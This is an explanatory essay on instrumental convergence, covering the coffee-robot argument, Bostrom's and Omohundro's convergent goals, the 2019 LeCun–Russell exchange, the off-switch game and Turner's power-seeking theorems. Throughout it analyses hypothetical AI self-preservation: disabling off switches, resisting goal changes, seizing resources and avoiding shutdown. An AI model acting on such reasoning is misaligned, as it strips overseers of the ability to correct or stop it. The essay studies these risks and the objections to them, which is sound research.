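# Instrumental convergence, and whether separating learning from valuing reduces it

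## Goals, rewards and world models

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, even though nobody programmed them to. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the well-known example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Jeff Hawkins, who studies how the neocortex learns and hopes to build machines on the same principles, rejects the worry that intelligent machines would behave this way. He holds that being intelligent means learning a model of the world, and that such a model, like a map, has no desires. If he is right, engineers could build a very intelligent machine with no tendency to protect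 itself, as long as they kept what it learns separate from what it values. Judging this dispute requires knowing what a goal is in a machine and which part of the machine holds it.

### Final and instrumental goals

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives filing tax returns as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone enjoys it, but people with little else in common all file because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things they care about. They would stop if the tax office abolished returns, whereas someone who gardens for pleasure would carry on even if vegetables became free.

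Engineers need something more exact than "wants", and they usually use a number. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, and training aims to make the total large. The reward hypothesis is the conjecture that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a number. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, leaves open whether this is true, since the answer depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

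### A very small Markov decision process

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

Take a robot that sweeps a floor, and suppose that the only thing that matters about the world is its battery.

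| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | Sweep | Low | 1 |
| Charged | Recharge | Charged | 0 |
| Low | Sweep | Low or flat, with equal chance | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | Charged | 0 |
| Flat | Either | Flat | 0 |

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "always sweep" or "sweep when charged, recharge when low". To compare policies, one adds up the expected rewards from each, usually with a discount. The reward now counts in full, the next one is multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1, the one after by γ², and so on. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so getting it sooner is slightly better. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step. A γ of 0.9 then corresponds to a horizon of about ten steps, and a γ of 0.5 to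 about two.

Set γ to 0.9 and write V for the expected discounted total from a given state. For the policy that always sweeps:

V(low) = 1 + 0.9 × ½ × V(low), so V(low) ≈ 1.82

V(charged) = 1 + 0.9 × V(low) ≈ 2.64

For the policy that recharges when low:

V(charged) = 1 + 0.9 × V(low)

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(charged)

which gives V(charged) ≈ 5.26 and V(low) ≈ 4.74. The only other policies recharge a battery that is already charged, for ever, and from there they earn nothing. Sweeping when charged and recharging when low is therefore the optimal policy, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total.

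Recharging earns no reward, and no entry in the last column favours a full battery. The optimal policy still includes recharging because later sweeping depends on it, which makes recharging a simple example of an instrumental goal. Whether recharging is optimal also depends on how much weight γ gives to later rewards. With γ at 0.5, continuing to sweep on a low battery is worth 1.33 and the recharging policy is worth only 0.67, so the optimal policy runs the battery flat. Recharging becomes optimal when γ rises above about 0.73.

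In real problems, the agent seldom sees the whole state of the world, there are too many states to list, and the agent isn't given the table in advance. Neural networks then replace the table's columns, and the agent has to learn from experience.

### Predicting and scoring

A world model is a learned version of the "next state" column. It predicts what will happen, including what would follow from an action. The "reward" column scores what happens. Either column can change without the other changing. Suppose the robot earned 1 for every step spent with a flat battery and nothing for sweeping. Every prediction in the table would still be correct, but the optimal policy would now be to sweep until the battery died.

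A robot with only the "next state" column could answer any question about where sweeping leads, but it would have no reason to sweep or to leave the floor dirty. To make it act, an engineer has to add a judge, which scores predicted outcomes as good or bad, and a planner, which searches for actions whose predicted outcomes the judge scores highly.

A common way to combine them is model predictive control. The planner proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts where each would lead, and the judge adds up the scores. The system takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. In the simplest version, the planner draws the sequences at random and keeps the best one.

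Murphy describes a system close to this textbook picture. UniSim, a network trained on large amounts of robotics and navigation data, generates video of what would follow from an action. A separate model that processes both images and text can score the video, and the planner picks the action sequence with the best score. Planning this way is slow because looking ten steps ahead along a hundred candidate sequences takes a thousand runs of the video model.

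Many systems separate prediction from valuing less cleanly. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, also has a learned world model and a planner that searches through it. But its designers trained the world model to predict rewards, the value of positions and the best moves, so information about what is good shapes the whole model. The world model in Dreamer 4, a later system, instead learned from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, with their key presses and mouse movements attached and no rewards. The researchers added rewards only afterwards, when they trained a policy inside the model's simulated play. So a world model can learn without rewards, though plenty of working designs use rewards to train it from the start.

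### Policies trained directly on reward

An agent can also work without a world model. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, makes the usual distinction between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. Model-based methods first learn how the environment behaves and then use this to find a policy, while model-free methods learn a policy, or an estimate of how much reward each action will bring, directly by trial and error.

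In the sweeping example, a model-free robot would begin by acting more or less at random. Whenever a run of actions earned more reward than usual, the training algorithm would make those actions slightly more probable in the states where the robot took them. After enough runs, the robot would recharge when its battery was low, but it would store only that rule, with no prediction that sweeping might drain the battery and no record that sweeping was its purpose. The reward function would be used only in training, so the trained robot could run without it.

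An agent that learns this way may need a great many interactions with the world to find a good policy, and on a real robot each one takes time and money. Many designs therefore combine this approach with a world model. Dreamer 4's policy was trained inside a world model, but after training it could choose actions without searching through predicted futures each time. So when a system acts as if it had weighed the consequences, an observer can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it weighed them before acting or learned the response during training.

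### How language models are made

Developers train today's language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in two broad stages. In pre-training, they adjust a very large neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This resembles training a world model, with text in place of battery levels. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which fits the scheme above slightly oddly. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete.

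Developers get the reward from several sources. For general tasks they often ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number r such that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either, and if A leads by two points, they would pick A about 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the pre-trained model, because otherwise training can overfit the reward. Another language model can replace the human raters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with a written "constitution" that describes the kinds of response that are desirable.

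In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no rater is needed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, this way. DeepSeek had a pre-trained model write a group of answers to each problem, then compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Training made the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

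The reward model is a separate network, but it is part of the training process. A single network answers the user's questions, and its weights hold both what it learned from text and whatever changes the rewards made. Murphy contrasts this with Dreamer 4, noting that in a language model, the policy and the world model are the same model. A language model has no reward column that an engineer could look up and edit. If it has anything like goals, they are spread through the same weights as its knowledge.

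### The orthogonality thesis

In the sweeping example, the accuracy of the predictions did not affect what the reward column contained. Bostrom states a general version of this, called the orthogonality thesis, in which almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or about calculating the digits of pi forever.

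Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that the thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a highly intelligent machine a goal of their choosing.

One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to understand what is good, and that this understanding would move it to act well. The objection fails if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough standing desire could override any motivation that came from moral beliefs, or a machine could be very intelligent and never acquire those beliefs.

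Bostrom's thesis depends largely on a narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Perhaps it is, but the man could still be a superb planner, which is all Bostrom's definition requires. Similarly, the thesis could hold even if a sand-counting machine would not be fully rational.

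Both sides of the dispute largely agree that goals are separate from intelligence. In lecture slides, Russell calls machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and he puts no limit on what the objectives are. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador start from a similar view, though they reject Russell's conclusion about the coffee robot. In the 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun quotes the argument from his article with Zador that intelligence no more generates a drive for domination than horns do. Russell did not claim that it does. He replied that nobody needs to put in such a drive, because an ordinary objective can cause the trouble. Hawkins also treats goals as separate from intelligence.

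Bostrom and Russell count the pursuit of objectives as part of intelligence, so every point on Bostrom's graph is an agent that already has some final goal, and Russell's robot has an objective from the start. Hawkins counts only the world model, which can exist without a goal and acquires one only when an engineer connects it to something that scores outcomes and picks actions.

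## Why different goals would lead to the same means

The sweeping robot recharges because it cannot sweep with a flat battery, and a robot built to mow lawns or carry post would recharge for the same reason. Steve Omohundro (2007) argues more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and guard their goals. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

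Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that an unplugged robot wins no games, more computing power helps it find better moves, and money buys chess books and tutors. The robot's goal includes no penalty for theft or murder.

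Bostrom took up the idea and stated it more cautiously. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and if this holds "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he infers that such goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The definition covers only what would help an agent, and an agent could overlook a useful means, though Bostrom thinks this becomes less likely as agents become more intelligent. He also avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist, whereas an agent can pursue a means without such an urge, as people do when they file tax returns.

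The difference between "could" and "would" also matters for Omohundro's version. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider it nearly certain that an AI of a generic design could end up with these drives, but they think further assumptions are needed to claim that it very likely would. Humans are an awkward case for the stronger claim, since many intelligent people make no effort to become more rational and reject high-powered careers.

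### Bostrom's five convergent goals

Bostrom's list consists of self-preservation, goal preservation (he calls it "goal-content integrity"), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

An agent whose final goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives, so it has a reason for self-preservation even if it places no value on its own survival. Omohundro expects a software agent to scatter copies of itself across different computers, so that losing one copy matters less. He thinks each copy would still have some reason to protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

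The case for goal preservation is similar, since an agent will do more for its present goals if it still has them later. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom considers goal preservation more basic than survival for programs that can copy themselves. Both allow exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it. It might delete part of its goals if that part took up a lot of storage and would hardly ever matter. Omohundro adds that a system facing destruction might accept altered goals if they preserved some of the original ones.

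Cognitive enhancement helps because a more intelligent agent tends to make better decisions, whatever the decisions are about. But intelligence takes resources to maintain. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. An agent with a reliable adviser may also not need much intelligence of its own. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes that cognitive enhancement belongs on the list, arguing that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people have reason to fear more capable AI.

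Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. Whether a technology is better depends on the agent's goals, and Bostrom points out that handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms.

Resources are useful because matter, energy and computing time can serve almost any goal. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence with modest aims would have reason to acquire a large amount of them, at least if it had no rivals. If it cared only about its home planet, for example, it could use resources from elsewhere to work out better plans for the planet and build stronger defences around it. Space probes that copied themselves would let it gather those resources with very little effort. Expansion might not be worth the effort for an agent without such technology, and an agent that started after its competitors might find nothing left to take.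 Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how competition between powerful agents would affect his examples.

### The argument in four steps

Omohundro and Bostrom both rely on roughly the following argument.

1. The system ranks outcomes, treating some as better than others.
2. It foresees the effects of its actions, including the effects on itself.
3. The same means lead to higher-ranked outcomes under many different rankings.
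4. The system chooses by rank, taking the action whose predicted outcome ranks highest.

Systems that meet all these conditions will often use the same means even if they rank outcomes very differently. Hawkins's map doesn't meet them all, because it ranks nothing. Neither does a program that predicts how various holidays would turn out and rates them, but doesn't use the ratings to choose its actions.

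In his talk, Omohundro argues that advanced systems would come to rank outcomes consistently even if engineers had not designed them to. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and other agents could make money from it. If it could modify itself, it would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem from economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising its expected utility, where utility is a number attached to each outcome.

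Armstrong and colleagues doubt that the pressure to become a strict maximiser would be so strong. People have inconsistent preferences and sometimes buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly. Becoming a strict maximiser is also risky, because an agent that didn't fully understand itself might leave something it valued out of the number it maximises and lose it for good.

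*You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, a short entry on Russell's slogan, includes the condition that the agent knows enough about its situation to see how its shutdown would stop the coffee from arriving. A robot that could plan a route to the kitchen but had no notion of its own off switch would not meet this condition.

### The coffee robot

A small calculation about Russell's coffee robot illustrates the argument. Suppose the robot values delivering the coffee at 1 and values nothing else. There is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch it off before it delivers. It can disable the switch beforehand, but the time and trouble of doing so would subtract c from that value.

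Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Disable the switch: 1 − c

The robot therefore disables the switch when c is below 0.1. If disabling it takes only a moment and c is 0.02, doing so is worth 0.98, and the robot goes ahead. If it takes so long that the coffee goes cold and loses a fifth of its value, disabling the switch is worth only 0.8, so the robot leaves it alone. When c is zero, the robot disables the switch if there is any chance of being shut down.

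The same calculation works for other goals. Let p be the chance of shutdown, and let D be how much higher the robot's own score is if it stays on. Disabling the switch gains p × D, so the robot does it when p × D is greater than c. The table keeps p at 0.1 and assumes any shutdown would come before the robot starts.

| Final goal | Leave the switch | Disable the switch | Robot disables it when |
|---|---|---|---|
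| Fetch one coffee, worth 1 | 0.9 | 1 − c | c < 0.1 |
| Win 50 games of chess, worth 1 each | 45 | 50 − c | c < 5 |
| Count 1,000 buckets of sand, worth 1 each | 900 | 1,000 − c | c < 100 |
| Be switched off, worth 1 | 0.1 | −c | Never |
| Do nothing, worth 1 | 1 | −c | Never |

The chess robot and the sand counter would lose more than the coffee robot by being switched off, so they would give up more to prevent it. A robot whose goal is to be switched off would leave the switch working even if disabling it took no effort. It would do better to press the switch itself, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from taping over it. A robot whose goal is to do nothing can achieve this whether it is on or off, and disabling the switch would defeat its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two other exceptions, the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent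 as possible.

A small change in a goal's wording can remove an exception. Suppose the idle robot instead scores 1 for each minute it spends switched on and idle, up to 100 minutes. Leaving the switch alone now scores 90. If disabling the switch takes one minute of activity, the robot can idle for the other 99 minutes and score 99, so it disables the switch. Self-preservation is useful for a great many of the goals one could give a robot, but not all, and the proportion depends on how one counts goals.

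These calculations treat shutdown as an accident unrelated to whether the coffee is a good idea. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) shows that if a person presses the switch at random, the robot never does better by leaving it working. The robot can do better by leaving it working if its goal is to give the person what they want, it is unsure what that is, and it expects the person to know.

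Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the person would welcome the coffee, making it worth 1, and a 0.1 chance that they would hate it, making it worth −1. The person will switch the robot off only if they would hate the coffee. Disabling the switch and delivering the coffee anyway is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even if disabling it takes no effort. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9. The chance of shutdown is the same as before, but this robot has a reason to keep its switch.

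### The 2019 exchange

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic and explains it to friends, while adults have stood up at his lectures, red in the face, to object. The best-known public argument about it took place on Facebook in September 2019, after LeCun posted *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article he and Zador had written for Scientific American. A commenter objected that power and survival help with almost any goal.

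Russell then described the coffee robot as a Markov decision process in which a person has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The optimal policy presses the button, even though the robot has no hatred or survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning researcher, asked LeCun to respond. Much of LeCun's response concerned safeguard terms that designers could add to the objective, but he and Zador also disputed the argument itself.

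LeCun pointed out that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. By the calculation above he is right, because staying on no longer adds any value. Nobody in the debate answered him. But people often want to stop a robot halfway through a job, when turning it off would still prevent it from delivering the coffee. Many jobs, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee, also have no natural end.

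An agent may have reason to continue even after finishing its job. Bostrom imagines an agent told to make 32 paperclips. It could never be certain that it had made 32 good ones, so if there were no penalty for checking, it would keep checking and gathering resources for more checks. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the similar case of filling a cauldron. For the coffee robot, suppose that a second look would raise the chance of a successful delivery from 0.999 to 0.9999. The look is worth 0.0009, so a very small penalty for using time and energy would be enough to make the robot skip it. LeCun's point therefore works well for short tasks where continuing carries a real penalty, and much less well for open-ended ones.

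Zador asked who had decided that switching off the person was the optimal solution. He argued that attacking people is dangerous because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, and that a robot powerful enough not to worry about this would have plenty of other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the decision process he had defined, and that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

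We can add Zador's risk to the calculation. If an attack succeeds with probability q and the robot loses everything when it fails, attacking is worth q and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9, so the robot should attack only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of winning. Shulman (2010) had already made a similar argument in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, that an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it has less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate. So Zador makes a good case that violence would seldom be the best means. But the robot would still gain up to 0.1 by avoiding shutdown, and it might lose less than that by quietly staying out of reach.

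LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. If they were as strong, he asked, why don't non-social animals such as orangutans try to dominate others? This also went unanswered at the time, but *Instrumental convergence*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, contains a useful reply. People on a plane bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, and they needed no separate desire to buy tickets. How much a ticket matters to them depends on how much the trip matters and whether they could get there another way.

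The same is true of the coffee robot. To protect its switch, it would give up as much as 0.1 of the coffee's value when the chance of shutdown is 0.1, and as much as 0.9 when the chance is 0.9. LeCun is right that this amount can never exceed the value of the coffee, but it can come close. Orangutans are weak evidence here, because an animal that lives mostly alone has little to gain from dominating others. LeCun and Zador also mention that male orangutans sometimes fight over access to females, when there is something to gain.

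The article's main argument is that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, while AI systems did not go through natural selection and so had no need to develop one. Russell agrees that AI systems have nothing like an instinct, and had written in Scientific American that a machine's wish to preserve itself is neither innate nor added by people. The coffee robot decided by comparing 0.9 with 1 − c, and it would make the same comparison whether evolution or an engineer had produced it.

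A later essay published by Human Progress defends the evolutionary view with a better example. No chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, even though this stops it from winning. The essay attributes this to the program's goal being confined to one game, or even one move, while evolved animals have goals that persist from one situation to the next. A simpler explanation is that the program's model contains only the board and the pieces, so it can't predict that someone will unplug it, and it has no action that would prevent this. Omohundro's chess robot has a model of the room, including the roboticist and the plug. Ordinary chess programs therefore show that an intelligent system can lack self-preservation if its model or its goal is narrow enough, but not that only evolution can produce self-preservation.

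It is less clear whether a useful robot would closely resemble Russell's. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a post written in response to the exchange, contrasts a machine that only carries cups with a general-purpose servant that can follow instructions it wasn't trained on. The servant would have to work out for itself that the coffee shouldn't be frozen, sent via Timbuktu, or replaced with a picture of coffee. The post suggests that a system that can work this out might also realize it should not kill anyone on the way, so generally intelligent machines could have some safeguards that nobody had to build in.

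Commenters replied that an agent can understand a request without having the objective of doing what the person really wants. A servant whose objective is a slightly wrong version of "satisfy requests" might fetch coffee perfectly and also breed beings who constantly make easy requests. One commenter added that Russell's conclusion requires an agent that plans far ahead and has a model that includes the relevant parts of the world. A cup carrier doesn't meet either condition, but a general-purpose servant might meet both.

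Bengio thought the debate came down to whether people can give machines the right objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting this right, while Russell would not accept that risk to humanity's survival.

Alex Turner, who was trying to prove results about instrumental convergence at the time, later reviewed the exchange and concluded that both sides had missed the question they needed to discuss. In his view, they should have specified a task environment, meaning the states the world can be in and what the agent can do in each, and the objectives they thought the agent might have. They could then have asked how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that an agent would learn to do it. Russell had in mind an environment where the robot can press a button to switch off the person without any drawback, while Zador had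 in mind one where people fight back. For a robot with the same goal, pressing the button can be the best plan in the first environment and a terrible one in the second. Turner went on to prove theorems about how often power-seeking is optimal in a given environment.

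## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

A robot at a junction can either switch itself off for good or walk into a hall, from which it can settle permanently in the kitchen, the office or the garden. It cares only about its average reward over a very long future, so the brief walk through the hall makes no difference. To represent our ignorance of what the robot values, we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state then has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. Three of the four require staying on, so staying on is optimal with probability 75 per cent.

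With k end states open instead of three, the probability is k/(k + 1), which is 50 per cent when k is 1 and 99 per cent when k is 99. This quantifies the third step of the argument, that the same means lead to higher-ranked outcomes under many different rankings. The probability also depends on how patient the robot is. If γ is 0, the robot compares only the rewards for the two possible next states, being off and being in the hall, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward.

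### Power and "most" reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extend this kind of counting to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent follows an optimal policy. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it in a state s by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

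Here V*(s) is the expected discounted total from s under an optimal policy for the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, and the factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5, the average reward, because the robot can do nothing to improve on it. The hall has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws.

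These figures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every function in it rewarded only being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function, or distribution of them, with its own rearrangements instead of relying on one distribution.

Their main theorem is about agents that maximise average reward. It compares two sets of long-run patterns, such as staying in one room for ever or circling between several. Most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set if two conditions hold. First, the larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some states in pairs turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger. At the junction, swapping "off" with "kitchen" is enough. Second, the states involved must play no part in any other pattern that could be optimal.

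"Most" is defined here over lists of reward functions, each made by taking one reward function and rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. In every list, at least as many functions must favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, so a tie satisfies the definition. If the larger set also contains an extra pattern that could be uniquely best, more functions favour it than the smaller set in at least some lists, but the theorem doesn't establish how many more.

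It follows that, for any single state where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. This applies to the kitchen as well as to being off. But a robot can pass through the kitchen on its way elsewhere, whereas it can't leave the off state, so to end up elsewhere it must never be off. A related result holds at every discount rate, but it requires the futures that follow the two actions to match step by step. The hall breaks that match, because a robot that switches itself off never passes through a hall.

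### Swapping rewards

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the proof with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Optimal choice |
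|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Swapping the rewards for the ghost and the cherry turns any row where dying is optimal into one where surviving is optimal. Two different rows can't turn into the same row, because repeating the swap restores the original. So surviving is optimal in at least as many rows as dying. Swapping the ghost's reward with the apple's instead gives two more rows where surviving is optimal, which makes the ratio two to one.

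Turner and colleagues show by counterexample that optimal policies don't seek power by definition. In their example, going north leads to a state with access to three end states, while going north-east leads to a state with access to only two of them. The northern state has more power (0.75 against 0.67), but going there is optimal with a probability of only one third, because it is a detour unless the best end state is the one that the north-eastern state can't reach.

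### Taking resources

Besides self-preservation, Bostrom's five goals include acquiring resources, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, and their agent adds up how much it values the state of each. Its resources, which can include energy, matter or technology, determine what it can do, and having more of them never takes an action away. The agent always picks the best strategy available to it.

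Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that returns whatever the agent puts in and at some point yields more. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually return the energy used to make them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and the yield from a cheap lunch there would raise its score elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, but no change there could lower its score by more than c, the same holds whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

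Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent values 1s, and can turn a 1 into permanent disorder to gain a unit of energy, which it can use to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere else. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to each 1 where people live and a value of 2 to each 1 in its laboratory. If it destroys a 1 where people live, it loses a value of 1 but can create a 1 in the laboratory with a value of 2. It therefore keeps destroying 1s where people live while there are 0s left in the laboratory, even though it places a positive value on the people's region.

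Reversing the two values would make the resources flow towards the people. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the agent would still rearrange the region to suit its own measure, the number of 1s, and people also want other things.

The results apply only where a cheap lunch exists, and a seizure that provoked the kind of retaliation Zador had in mind would not be a cheap lunch. The model can also barely represent retaliation, because regions can affect one another only through the agent's resources. It therefore gives good reason to think that an agent would take resources nobody can defend. Where people can defend them, the losses from conflict would have to be estimated outside the model.

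### Agents that do not choose optimally

Real systems seldom find optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. An agent's choice depends on some setting, which could be a reward function or just a number. The choice is n-retargetable from A to B if every setting that makes the agent favour A has n rearrangements that make it favour B, with no setting counted twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many make the agent favour B as make it favour A. If none leaves the agent evenly split, B's share is at least n/(n + 1).

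Suppose Pac-Man's choice depends on a setting from 1 to 6, and he goes to the ghost on 1 and to the fruit on the rest. He isn't maximising anything, but five of the six settings keep him alive. If he went to the ghost under every setting, he would not be retargetable, and the theorem would not apply to him.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a room with a key, and there is a sword a few rooms away. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so a reward for the sword can't affect what it learns. An algorithm that can explore the nearby rooms will stay for the key if the key is worth more, and leave for the sword if the sword is worth more. They speculate that training advanced agents in the real world would work the same way, with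 most reward functions producing agents that seek power.

The prediction also depends on whether the setting rewards moves themselves or what the player sees later. Suppose four of the player's five possible first moves are fatal and only going down is safe. If the setting rewards each move, most settings make the player choose a fatal one, by four to one. If it rewards what the player sees much later in the game, most settings can favour going down. The same theorem can therefore predict early death or survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that value moves for their own sake less worrying, but also less useful.

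### Goals that fit the training

Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and a trained agent may not pursue the one it was trained on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for both points. They assume that the agent learns some reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that each such function is equally likely.

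For example, researchers trained an agent in the game CoinRun by rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. An agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to reach the end would both have earned the reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state from its training. Swapping the rewards of two new states therefore produces a reward function that fits the training as well as the original did. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting. If there are n such states worth travelling to, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit its training.

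A state is worth travelling to, in this sense, if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. If the agent reaches it on the tenth step and then stays, the total is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.82. More states meet this condition for more patient agents, and these agents avoid shutdown under a larger share of reward functions.

Two of the assumptions make avoiding shutdown more likely. Rewards are never negative, so continuing is never penalized, and the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but other rewards repeatedly. The most important assumption is that no training state is reachable, because it means training places no limits on what the agent values in the new situation. CoinRun doesn't fully support that last claim. The agent learned the wrong goal, but it ran to the end of the level, where training had always rewarded it for going,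 rather than to an arbitrary new place.

### Designers and moral agents

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely than others. This can greatly change the result. Suppose that developers succeed 90 per cent of the time in making the robot at the junction prefer being off when people want it off, and that its rewards are random the rest of the time. The robot then stays on against their wishes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5 per cent. The counting argument provides the 0.75 but not the 0.1, which depends on how well training works.

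The philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his main objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the correct moral ranking of these options put something other than helping at the top, yet nobody would conclude that a moderately decent agent is likely to harm her. He also objects that the theorems are supposed to apply to agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but model those agents as too simple to consider any reasons against doing so.

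The orthogonality thesis is a partial reply, since it allows for an agent that understands those reasons and is not moved by them. But Thorstad is right that the theorems cannot establish how likely training is to produce such an agent.

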